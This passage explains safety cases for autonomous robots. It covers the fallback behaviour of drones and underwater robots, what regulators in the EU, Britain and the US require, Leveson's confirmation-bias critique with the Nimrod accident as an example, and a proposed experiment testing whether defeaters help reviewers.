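Participants wanted the safety case to state its assumptions about both the robot and its surroundings, and to cover fallback behaviour as well as normal operation. The nuclear example shows why, because its description assumes that radiation in the room stays stable once the robot is inside. A radiation meter on the robot could detect when this is no longer true.

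The fallbacks in the other examples need similar attention. The underwater robots return to the surface after a fault, which makes them easy to collect but could bring one up beneath a boat. The drone may land immediately if its battery runs low, but on a fire patrol the ground below could be burning.

Participants wanted guarantees that a person can intervene when necessary, but they also wanted the safety case to allow for the absence of human oversight. A developer could satisfy both requests by showing that a person can take over and that the robot copes if nobody does.

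Abeywickrama and colleagues pooled the answers to keep the regulators anonymous and gave no counts, so a given request may have come from one regulator or all six. The workshop is useful evidence of what British regulators may ask for, but it can't show whether meeting those requests prevents accidents.

One proposal is to write reference cases that developers could adapt to new robots, which would save time and preserve good practice. But a template written for one site may include assumptions that are false at another. If the campus team adapted a case from a hospital, it might copy the claim that the robot's route is always dry.

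### What the law requires

Legal requirements differ between cars and other machines, and much of the law doesn't ask for a safety case by name.

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies to most campus robots until Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027. Both require manufacturers to assess risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to keep a technical file. The new regulation also covers hazards from machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. An outside body must assess certain self-evolving systems that perform safety functions, and, where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must let a supervisor monitor them remotely. The technical file can contain much of the evidence for a safety case, but it doesn't have to include an argument about hazards the manufacturer hasn't listed.

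Driverless cars in the EU need approval before sale. Under a 2022 regulation, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety concept, test results and safety management system. The manufacturer must also report safety problems that arise in service, which makes the process closer to a safety case that continues after launch.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving cars to the safety standard of careful and competent human drivers. According to Hawkins and colleagues, none of the three standards offered in an earlier public consultation won a majority; the other two were a driver who causes no accidents and one who is safer than average. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. British manufacturers of other robots follow 2008 machinery regulations based on the old EU directive. Employers who use robots must also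 protect the public as far as is reasonably practicable, under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

American carmakers have traditionally certified their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which contain few rules on how driving software should behave. The federal regulator mostly acts after a defect appears, as it did in the Waymo recalls, while states such as California decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. The United States has no equivalent of the EU's general approval scheme for machinery. A campus robot there is subject mainly to workplace safety law, local rules and the threat of a lawsuit.

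These differences affect when regulators are likely to discover that a hazard is missing from the safety case. An authority that examines a car before sale may find the omission in the documents, whereas a regulator that relies on recalls usually finds it only after an incident.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She would rather engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

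The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. It left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The campus team could make the same mistake after fifty uneventful trips past the glass door.

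Supporters reply that the Nimrod's safety case was badly done, and that a bad test report wouldn't be a reason to stop testing. Haddon-Cave himself recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer, and renaming them "risk cases", rather than abolishing them. Defeaters are another answer to Leveson, because they make engineers attack their own argument. They work best when someone outside the team writes them, since a team under pressure to launch may list only the doubts it can already answer.

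The alternatives to a safety case have their own biases. An engineer working through a checklist can also stop looking for hazards once every box is ticked, and the checklist may not explain why each item is there. A safety case at least sets out the reasoning, so an outsider can object to a particular step unless the company keeps the document secret.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but it changed the regulator and other rules at about the same time, so a fall in accidents wouldn't show which change was responsible. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues reported finding faulty reasoning in real safety arguments. Writing an argument down therefore doesn't guarantee that it is sound, although it makes faults easier to find.

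An experiment could at least test whether defeaters help reviewers. Researchers could give each reviewer a safety case with one serious hazard removed, and ask half of them to write down their doubts before making a decision. If 50% of reviewers normally notice the gap and listing doubts raises this to 70%, the researchers would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would require many safety engineers, but it would cost far less than making 300,000 deliveries.
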